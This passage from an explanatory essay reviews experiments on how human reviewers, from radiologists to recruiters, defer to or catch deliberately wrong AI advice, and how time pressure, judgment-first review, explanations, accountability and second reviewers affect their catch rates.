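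To measure reliance, the researchers divided how far an expert's estimate moved after seeing the AI's estimate by the sum of that movement and the gap that remained between the two. An expert who first estimated 20%, saw the AI's estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The average score was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a small but statistically significant rise.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stuck on Suggestions* that it is generally rational to give a well-meant and independent second opinion about half the weight. An index of 0.49 therefore needn't mean that the experts relied on the AI too much. Their average error fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown.

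The same data show how often the AI did harm. One kind of DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted how often an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of that threshold and the expert then followed a wrong AI estimate to the other side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, 19 with the countdown and 19 without. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure (about 28 percentage points, against 19 without it). *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) first reported these counts and cautions that the study may have been too small to reveal an effect on how often the errors occur.

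The 7% rate is hard to interpret. The 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong, so the rate must be higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. But people who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, rarely give the same number both times, so some correct estimates would have become incorrect even without AI. The same variation also raises the reliance index. The experiment had no group that did both rounds without AI, which would have shown how large these effects were.

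The experts also gave the AI more weight when its estimate was close to their own mistaken first estimate. In those cases they weighted the AI's estimate more heavily than their own, but when the two were far apart they weighted it slightly less than their own. This tendency to accept confirmation was, if anything, weaker under the countdown, so removing the countdown can't be relied on to correct it.

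### When hurry makes people follow the AI less

Earlier research on time pressure is contradictory. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Rice and others in which people depended more on automation when short of time, and a 2022 paper by Rieger and Manzey in which people depended on it less.

Part of the explanation may be when in the decision time runs out. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, had people answer first, see the AI's suggestion, and then make a final decision. They separately varied the time for studying the case and the time for the final decision. The effect of study time depended on the task, but participants who had longer for the final decision were more likely to follow the AI. This is the opposite of what we would expect if extra time simply made people check the AI more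 carefully.

One way to reconcile this with the alien puzzles is that hurried people tend to keep the answer they already have. People who saw the AI's answer first would keep that one, while people who had already committed to their own would need time to be persuaded out of it. Participants in Cao and colleagues' experiment did generally stick to their first responses. This explanation is tentative, because Swaroop and colleagues found slightly more overreliance under the clocks even among people who answered first. Their clocks put pressure on both stages, so the two effects may have partly cancelled out.

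Reviewers who follow the AI more often aren't necessarily overrelying on it, since its suggestions may be right. Still, extra time can have different effects before reviewers commit to an answer than after they have seen the AI's, so "give reviewers more time" is too vague as advice.

### How much overreliance is left

Three of these experiments allow a rough comparison of how often people went along with the AI's mistakes when hurried and when given longer.

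| Task | Measure | Hurried | More time | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien puzzles, AI's answer first | Flawed recommendations accepted | 59% | 41% | 69% |
| Student predictions | Seeded errors accepted | 52% | 33% | 63% |
| Tumour estimates | Correct judgments overturned | 6.8% | 6.8% | 100% |

Extra time removed about a third of the accepted errors in the two online tasks. It removed none among the pathologists, but with 19 cases on each side, the true effect could easily be substantial. Attention is one of several limits on reviewers in such tasks.

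The remaining two-thirds includes errors that people would have made on their own, so not all of it is deference. Only the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues directly measured the AI's influence in the cases in question, where that influence accounted for about two-fifths of the misses. That share depends heavily on how hard the task is and how accurate people believe the AI to be, so it shouldn't be applied to hospitals or benefits offices.

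The AI in these experiments was also wrong so often that few organisations would deploy it. Four in ten recommendations were flawed in the alien puzzles and about the same share in the student predictions, and the tumour detector made substantial errors on around half the images. Participants therefore had good reason to stay alert and little chance to develop the trust that comes from weeks of correct outputs.

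### Rare errors and long sessions

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which, when targets are rare, searchers give up sooner and become more willing to decide that nothing is there, but remain just as able to tell a target from a harmless lookalike. A reviewer whose AI is wrong once in 200 cases might therefore stop looking after 20 seconds, even with the whole afternoon free.

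Fatigue is a separate worry. During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. The psychologist Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance also dropped after half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it is why rules require airport baggage screeners to take a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

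Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, where missing a signal has no consequences. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 indexed studies of the vigilance decrement but only four earlier studies of real work, which had mixed results. In one of those four, baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour detected simulated weapons just as well as colleagues who stopped after 20 minutes.

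English breast screening provided a much larger test. Two experts independently examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches. If both go through a batch in the same order, they may both be tired when they reach the same women, and may miss the same cancers. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports the CO-OPS trial, in which some pairs of readers worked in opposite orders. The aim was to reduce the covariance in Ghanem's formula by having one reader fresh when examining the women the other examined while tired, even though each reader would still get just as tired. The screening found cancer in 0.88% of women when the readers used opposite orders and in 0.87% when they used the same order, a difference that was not significant.

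A later analysis of the trial's data suggests why. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied 360 experts reading mammograms from more than a million women and found no fall in the share of cancers detected over 200 consecutive cases without a substantial break. They also counted cancers diagnosed within three years of screening, so they could measure missed cancers as well as detected ones. The experts also got faster, from 74 seconds per case to 55, and recalled fewer women for further tests, from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th case.

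A recall resembles an override because the reader declines to let the case pass. The recall rate fell by 30%, but the readers caught just as many cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Someone monitoring only the recall rate might have concluded that the readers were tired and needed rest.

These readers were specialists who chose their own pace and breaks, and they weren't checking an AI. They also knew that a colleague would read every case too. NIHR's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, a summary by the UK health research funder, limits the trial's findings to programmes with two readers. In Norwegian screening data, though, the rate of detected cancers fell by 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. So the mammography results show that half an hour of monitoring doesn't inevitably ruin performance, but they don't show that reviewers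 would stay accurate at any pace an employer set.

Reviewers seem to do worse when they work longer hours. *Fatigue in radiology*, a research review, describes a study of ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. Serious discrepancies between their first reports and the final ones rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. In another study, covering 2.9 million examinations, major discrepancies were more common with longer shifts and heavier workloads. These are correlations, and busy shifts may bring harder cases, but a 20-minute experiment can't detect this kind of decline.

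A timer is a poor imitation of a workload in other ways too. As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, pathologists at work face a pile of specimens rather than a countdown for each one. They can hurry through the easy cases and save time for the doubtful ones, which a fixed ten-second limit prevents. They may also feel pressure from colleagues waiting for the result. The participants in these experiments checked a medicine, a pass-or-fail prediction or a percentage, while a reviewer of an AI-written report might spend most of the available time reading it.

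The first alien experiment suggests one further difference, because people kept hurrying after the clocks were gone, even though they had worked under them for only five minutes. If a year of hurrying has a similar effect, reviewers may keep approving cases at the old speed for some time after their employer halves their caseload. An employer that ran a pilot and measured their catch rate in the first week could wrongly conclude that lack of time had never been the problem.

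## Experiments in which reviewers defer without being hurried

Other researchers don't hurry participants. They deliberately give people, often professionals, wrong advice and count how many follow it. A high count doesn't prove deference, because participants may have barely looked at the case or lacked the skill to judge it. To rule out these explanations, researchers have to record how long participants look at each case and how well they judge cases without advice, as well as how they respond to wrong advice. Few experiments record all three.

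### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, but the researchers controlled the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

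| Radiologists | Correct ratings, correct suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop from 80% to 20% is the difference between getting correct advice and getting wrong advice. We can't tell how much of it was damage done by wrong advice, because nobody read the mammograms unaided. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated half of the 12 mammograms correctly on their own, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points. If they would have rated only a quarter correctly, it lowered their accuracy by five points, and most of their errors came from a lack of skill. Similarly, the very experienced radiologists may have done better because they were more independent or because they were better at reading mammograms.

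The average reading time per mammogram fell as the experiment went on, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiologists' society that published the study. Growing trust in the AI could explain this, but so could practice.

### The same X-rays with and without advice

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decide each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The first session had no AI. In the other three, each X-ray came with a label, "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly from an AI program. The researchers had chosen the labels themselves and made 12 of them wrong. One radiologist partly saw through the cover story, so the results include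 only the other five.

Four of the wrong labels described a cancer as normal. Without AI, the radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers. When they saw the wrong label, they missed between 21% and 33%, depending on the session. Lack of skill can't explain the increase, because the same people had recognised nearly all of these cancers before. In the earlier formula (catch rate = e × s × i), s was about 0.97, and e × i was between 0.69 and 0.82.

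The other eight wrong labels described healthy patients as abnormal. The radiologists asked for an unnecessary scan in 51% of these cases without AI and in 81% to 86% with it. Hiding the AI's answer would therefore have prevented only about two-fifths of the unnecessary scans, compared with nearly all of the missed cancers.

Five radiologists reading four cancers made only 20 judgments per session, so the true miss rate without AI could be as high as 16%.

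Bernstein and colleagues also tested whether radiologists defer more when the AI's result is kept on file. They told the radiologists in one session that the result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted. The X-rays and labels were identical in both. The radiologists asked for unnecessary scans in 86% of cases when the result would be kept and 80.5% when it would be deleted (p = 0.03). They also missed more cancers when it would be kept (33% against 27%), though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that agreeing feels safer when there is a record of any disagreement. If so, some of the deference had nothing to do with how convincing the AI was. The effect was modest, but it might be larger in ordinary practice, because these radiologists knew that nobody would sue them.

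In the final session, the supposed AI drew a box around the suspicious area whenever it labelled an X-ray abnormal. The radiologists then missed 21% of the mislabelled cancers, compared with 33% in the equivalent session without boxes. The improvement is surprising because the X-rays showing those cancers were labelled "Normal" and so had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on other X-rays, leaving them more for these. That would make attention part of the problem even in an experiment without a deadline. But the session with boxes always came last, so the radiologists may have missed fewer cancers because they knew the X-rays better by then.

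### Looking and judging

A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham tracked readers' eyes to learn whether misled radiologists looked less carefully or looked just as carefully but judged differently, which error counts can't show. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes the study. Ten readers examined 60 mammography cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious regions. For cancers that the tool failed to mark, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%.

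Readers' eye movements changed far less than their detection rate, which fell by 45%. They fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47 (about 6% less), and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56 (about 4% less). Both changes were statistically significant, but their small size suggests that the readers were still looking and had become more willing to decide that nothing was there. The evidence isn't conclusive, because these averages don't show whether anyone's gaze landed on the tumour.

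Laboratory work by Manzey and colleagues separates looking from judging more directly. Some participants followed a wrong recommendation even after opening the information that contradicted it. On Parasuraman and Manzey's account, this could still be a failure of attention, as with the loan officer and the payslip. But these participants already had the evidence on the screen, so more time to find it wouldn't have helped.

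In Chen's experiment, the tool's false alarms did no comparable damage. Among healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, readers cleared 39% with its help and 21% without it. The tool gives each mark a suspicion score out of 100 and shows any region that scores at least ten. One healthy case had marks with scores of 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers flagged it when working alone, but only two did with the tool. Perhaps the low scores reassured them about regions they would have worried about anyway. Readers in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment saw only the label "Abnormal", without a low score that could reassure them.

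Readers can also spend less time looking at images without being hurried. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, an experiment with an unusually high proportion of cancers, the average time readers took to decide after seeing the images fell from 21 seconds to 13 when AI was available. The share of cancers they caught fell by 7%, while the share of healthy cases they cleared rose by 28%. The shorter times alone could be mistaken for a sign that these readers had too many cases. But AI doesn't always speed readers up. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which reading took 63 seconds without AI and 72 with it, and Chen's readers took longer when there were more marks to check.

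### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's field experiment measured time, unaided accuracy and reliance together. The 181 freelance recruiters were hired for an hour at their usual rates, which averaged about $40. Each assessed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview for a software job, judging only by mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken a maths test in an OECD survey, so each decision had a right answer. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

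One group had no AI, and each of the others had an AI that was correct about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each decision. The table covers the remaining 32.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | 99% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
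| Agreed with the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Catch rate (calculated) | – | 95% | 52% | – |
| False rejection rate (calculated) | – | 31% | 22% | 15% |

The paper doesn't give the last two rows, but they follow approximately from the others. Let A be the share of cases in which the recruiter agrees with the AI, α the AI's accuracy and h the recruiter's accuracy. Disagreements are either correct, when the AI is wrong (share x), or mistaken, when the AI is right (share y). Then x + y = 1 − A and x − y = h − α, which gives

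catch rate = x / (1 − α) = (1 − A + h − α) / [2(1 − α)]

Lack of time was clearly not the problem. Reviewers had an hour for 44 applications, or 82 seconds each before subtracting time for the instructions and questionnaires, and even the slowest group spent only 30 seconds on each.

In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, although the title suggests that good AI made people careless. Recruiters with the weakest AI were the exception, taking ten seconds longer. They clicked on only slightly more information, a difference that could be due to chance, so they seem to have spent most of the extra time thinking about the same material.

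The claim that the better AI led to worse decisions is also weaker than it sounds. The difference between 75% and 74% correct could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the gap was larger but still only borderline significant (p = 0.06).

Recruiters with the AI that was 85% accurate would have been right more often if they had always followed it. They overruled it in 26% of cases, and it was right in about 70% of those. So they accepted nearly half of its mistakes and rejected over a fifth of its correct recommendations. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study also lost accuracy by overruling the AI when it was right.

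Recruiters caught 95% of the weaker AI's mistakes but only 52% of the better one's. The weaker AI may have kept them alert, as Dell'Acqua argues, or its mistakes may have been easier to spot, since a better algorithm tends to fail only on the harder cases. Checking how often recruiters without AI correctly judged the applications each AI got wrong would help distinguish between these explanations.

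Experienced recruiters were more likely to depart from the AI's advice, and they accounted for nearly all of the benefit from the 75% AI. But because they sometimes overruled the near-perfect AI too, it raised their accuracy by only 11 percentage points, compared with 17 for less experienced recruiters.

### Advice from language models

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they wanted. In one group, the model's suggestions contained serious, deliberate errors in three of the cases. Despite their training, the physicians in this group reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions.

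The training didn't make these physicians immune, but Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have helped. Like the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the trial also had no group without AI advice. Part of the difference between its two groups may therefore come from good suggestions helping one rather than bad suggestions harming the other.

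People also defer to human experts in this way. Sánchez cites another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, which they believed came from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases.

Physicians can also fail to use good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done much better by copying its answers. The trial didn't measure why they gained so little, but they may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

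In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject a language model's diagnosis and recommendation for each of 21 fictional patients with common complaints. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones.

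On a seven-point scale, participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than correct ones, yet they still accepted half of the wrong ones. This could be deference, but the researchers didn't test how well participants could diagnose the patients alone, and diagnosis isn't usually a nurse's job. The figures also include decisions made under time pressure, because they combine one set of patients with no time limit and another with a limit of 45 seconds per patient.

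### Doctors who stopped dangerous advice

Intensive-care doctors did much better in a simulated ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 physicians treat six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room had a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The physicians were under no time pressure, and the researchers had estimated about seven minutes per patient.

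Each physician examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. After seeing the AI's recommended doses, they gave their own final doses and said whether they would stop a machine from automatically giving the AI's doses. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% in the paper's abstract also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion.

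The catch rate was this high partly because the unsafe doses were extreme. One recommendation, for example, was to sharply increase the blood-pressure drug for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that subtler errors might have got through more often. Nobody knows the ideal doses for an individual patient with sepsis, so competent doctors will often disagree, and stopping 29% of the safe advice is less excessive than it seems.

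The physicians also resisted pressure from a colleague. For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse tried up to three times to talk them out of their decision and succeeded only 5% of the time.

The researchers also measured how far physicians moved their own doses towards the AI's, as a share of the original gap between the two. This share, however, didn't differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A physician may therefore block a dangerous dose and still prescribe one closer to it than they first intended.

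Dermatologists also showed some resistance in a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 of them relied little on an AI's advice. But low reliance doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch most of the AI's errors, and it can mean that they ignore good advice too.

### Why some reviewers resist

A measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime") shows how well reviewers tell good advice from bad, regardless of how readily they reject advice in general:

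d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A reviewer who rejects right and wrong outputs at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is. The calculation below treats each group as a single reviewer, so it gives only a rough comparison.

| Reviewers | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ |
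|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care physicians | 83% | 29% | 1.5 |
| Nurses and physicians, written cases | 50% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Recruiters with 75% AI | 95% | 31% | 2.1 |
| Recruiters with 85% AI | 52% | 22% | 0.8 |

If Choudhury and colleagues' participants had been as ready to reject advice as the intensive-care physicians, with no change in their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect, they would have caught about 66% of the errors instead of 50%. So roughly half of the gap between the two groups comes from readiness to reject advice, which deference would lower. The other half comes from the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect, which depends on skill, on how closely people check and on how obvious the errors are. For the recruiters, this ability accounts for most of the gap.

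Skill alone explains less than one might expect. Experience made a considerable difference in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but junior and senior intensive-care physicians stopped unsafe advice at similar rates (79% and 83%), probably because the errors were obvious to both. The juniors asked for a second opinion far more often (70% of the time, against 28% for the seniors).

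Differences in how easily reviewers can check the AI's output would explain more of the results. A reader can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, but when a mark is missing, they don't know where to look. Chen's readers handled false marks well but missing marks badly. Sánchez suggests that the same factor explains why AI has helped doctors to detect cancers but not to solve complex written cases, where checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is a hypothesis, and none of these experiments varied the effort of checking while keeping the errors the same.

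Experience of the AI's mistakes is a less convincing explanation. Recruiters who knew from their instructions and from practice that their AI was often wrong did slow down. But Choudhury and colleagues' participants accepted half of their AI's mistakes, even though it was wrong more than half the time, they learned after every case whether its advice had been right, and they lost points for accepting wrong advice. Their trust declined only slightly over the 21 cases, and only in one of the two sets.

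The intensive-care physicians had also examined the patient and chosen a dose before they saw the AI's, while Choudhury and colleagues' participants saw the patient's details and the recommendation on the same screen. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians suggest that this difference mattered. They looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they didn't go back to the chart or the monitor any more often. They may have recognised the danger by comparing the recommendation with the dose they had already chosen.

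## Experiments on changes to the review procedure

An organisation could try to reduce deference by requiring reviewers to reach their own answer before seeing the AI's, as the intensive-care physicians did. It could also show reviewers an explanation of the AI's answer, hold them accountable, withhold information that might sway them, change who pays them, or add a second reviewer. Researchers have tested all of these measures, though not always on people reviewing AI. Several take extra time per case, so reviewers may become more independent but get through fewer cases.

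### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

In judgment-first review, the reviewer makes a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, so the answer can't anchor that first judgment. If the two disagree, the reviewer has a specific reason to look again.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw a photo of a meal and had to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements. In a quarter of cases, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

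Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first, an approach known as cognitive forcing. They had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Three forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: participant chose the AI's ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
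| AI wrong: participant chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| All cases: participant chose the right ingredient | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter. But when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people with no AI, and across all cases they were no more accurate than people who saw the suggestion immediately. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people using the forcing designs chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They probably caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its good advice.

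The 48% figure combines all three designs, which didn't differ significantly from one another, so it is weaker evidence for judgment-first review than it looks. The design with a 30-second wait gave people more time with the photo but didn't require them to commit to an answer. If waiting works as well as answering first, some of the gain may come from attention rather than independence. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, answering first clearly reduced overreliance only under time pressure.

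*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) found no gain from having reviewers answer before they saw the AI's verdict. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's verdict before hearing each recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the verdict and could change their answer. Everyone could replay a recording as often as they liked, so a shortage of time is unlikely to explain the results.

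The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, then made it steadily worse. It was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. Participants' final answers were right 81% of the time in the first ten cases and 58% in the last ten. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last ten cases, 58% is also the share of its errors that participants caught there. Participants who saw the AI's verdict first caught 65% of these errors, while those who answered first caught 52%, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

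These results don't establish that answering first does harm, because each group had only 24 people, who varied a lot. A simple comparison of the two groups in that block, using the published averages and spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.09. The researchers found that the groups changed differently over the four blocks (p = 0.037) but did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.72). In the last block, the sound and the picture on the screen came from different recordings, and Schlicker and colleagues can't say whether this mismatch or the AI's errors mainly produced the pattern.

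Among participants who answered before seeing the AI's verdict, the accuracy of first answers didn't fall significantly over the four blocks. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so correct first answers contradicted it and incorrect ones agreed with it. Final answers were less accurate than first answers, so participants must have given up correct answers after seeing the AI disagree. They had already answered correctly, so a lack of time or ability doesn't explain those errors.

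### Why answering first helped with meals but not heart sounds

One reason may be that people made little effort without the forcing designs. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, which suggests that many of them barely studied the photo. Almost any interruption might have helped them. By contrast, the physicians who saw the AI's verdict first still listened to the recording and caught 65% of the errors in the last block.

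Participants also had different ways to settle a disagreement with the AI. The meal AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so someone who had noticed rice in the photo could see that rice was missing from the list. The heart-sound AI gave only a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal", so physicians had to weigh their own hearing against a machine with a reported accuracy of 96%. If a physician is right 75% of the time and the two make independent mistakes, the AI should be right eight times as often as the physician when they disagree. Deferring would have been sensible if the reported accuracy had still been true. It no longer was, but only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

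Answering first may have made the physicians doubt themselves, since they repeatedly saw the AI contradict them. Their confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians questioned their own judgment rather than the AI's.

If they are right, judgment-first review protects the reviewer's first answer but not the final one. It should work best when the reviewer can find out who is right, as the intensive-care physicians could.

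Cognitive forcing has also failed when taught in a class. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on cases that doctors and language models both get wrong, cites a 2014 trial in which medical students learned the techniques and had to apply them on their own. The training didn't reduce their diagnostic errors. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that measures built into the moment of decision work better than teaching, so the trial is weaker evidence about procedures that reviewers can't skip.

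### Explanations

An explanation can show a reviewer where the AI went wrong, or it can make a wrong answer more convincing. In the effort model described earlier, an explanation should reduce overreliance if it lowers c, the effort of checking.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits led out, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

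Without the route, people overrelied more as the mazes got harder. The route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares across, but not in those 10 or 25 squares across. The researchers had expected no benefit in the smallest mazes, because people can solve those about as easily as they can check a route, but they had expected one in the medium mazes. The results fit the theory that explanations help more when they save more work, but researchers can't yet use it to predict how much work an explanation has to save to reduce overreliance.

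Four further experiments varied the explanations and the rewards. People overrelied less when a correct answer earned them more money, and also when the explanation was easier to use. A highlighted route, for example, takes less effort to check than written directions ("left, up, right"), which the reader has to trace square by square. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice about effort rather than a fixed feature of human thinking. They think many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task.

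A field experiment with written reasons had a less encouraging result. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues describe how 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 innovations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the innovations were entries to a global health competition, and 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were not. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw the AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

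Evaluators who saw the AI's reasons agreed with it more often than those who saw only its recommendation, but their decisions were no better. Both groups did better than evaluators without AI. The increase in agreement depended on how persuasive the reasons were and how consistent across the judging criteria. Evaluators seem to have treated a coherent explanation as evidence that the recommendation was right. Lane and colleagues also found signs that the reasons may lead people to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

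The two results are consistent if what matters is how much work it takes to check the AI's explanation. A reviewer can check a route through a maze by looking for places where it crosses a wall. If the AI writes that an applicant's plan is unrealistic, the evaluator has to study the plan to find out whether that's true, which means doing the original task and reading the AI's explanation as well. Errors were also easier to catch in the mazes because a wrong answer always came with an explanation that exposed the error, whereas a language model can write a plausible case for a wrong answer.

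An experiment summarised by the research site Science to Startup had a similar result to the evaluator study. Written explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, whether right or wrong, and didn't meaningfully change the accuracy of their decisions.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool that explained its assessments of skin conditions. Persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the AI, whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training. Laypeople who can't judge the medical content have little to go on except how convincing it sounds, so a lack of expertise can cause deference as well as missed errors.

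### Making reviewers answerable

Making reviewers answer for their decisions raises L, the effort model's term for a reviewer's personal loss from a missed error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* with students who monitored a simulated flight using an imperfect automated aid. Some expected to have to justify their performance afterwards.

Students who expected to justify their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer mistakes than the rest. They were less likely to miss events that the aid had failed to report, and less likely to follow its instructions when other instruments contradicted them. The researchers attributed the missed events to lapses of vigilance, and the wrongly followed instructions to a mixture of overlooking information and believing that the aid was more likely to be right. Accountability therefore seems to improve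 both attention and independence.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. They may already have been more careful, so an employer can't assume that announcing a new policy will produce the same behaviour.

What reviewers have to justify also matters. Reviewers who expect to justify mainly their disagreements with the AI are safest agreeing with it, as with the Home Office tool and the radiologists whose AI results stayed on file. To hold reviewers accountable for accuracy instead, an organisation has to find out the right answer in at least some of the cases they approved.

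### Adding a second reviewer

*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation hadn't reported and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events. The participants were students, but a 2001 follow-up found automation bias in professional aircrews too. In that experiment, neither training nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation's information helped.

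Crew members share instruments and automation, so they resemble two reviewers sharing a screen more than two working separately. Suppose the first reviewer misses 40% of the AI's errors. If a second reviewer starts afresh and misses 40% of those, 16% of all the errors get through. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and therefore misses 90% of them, 36% get through. The organisation then pays for a second review of every approved case but catches only four more of every hundred errors the AI makes.

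The second reviewer has several reasons to check less closely. A colleague has already approved the case and will share the blame if it goes wrong. Errors are also rarer by this stage, and those that remain are likely to be harder to spot. In the first section's grading example, the error rate falls from 10% of all answers to less than 7% of the approved ones (60 of 915).

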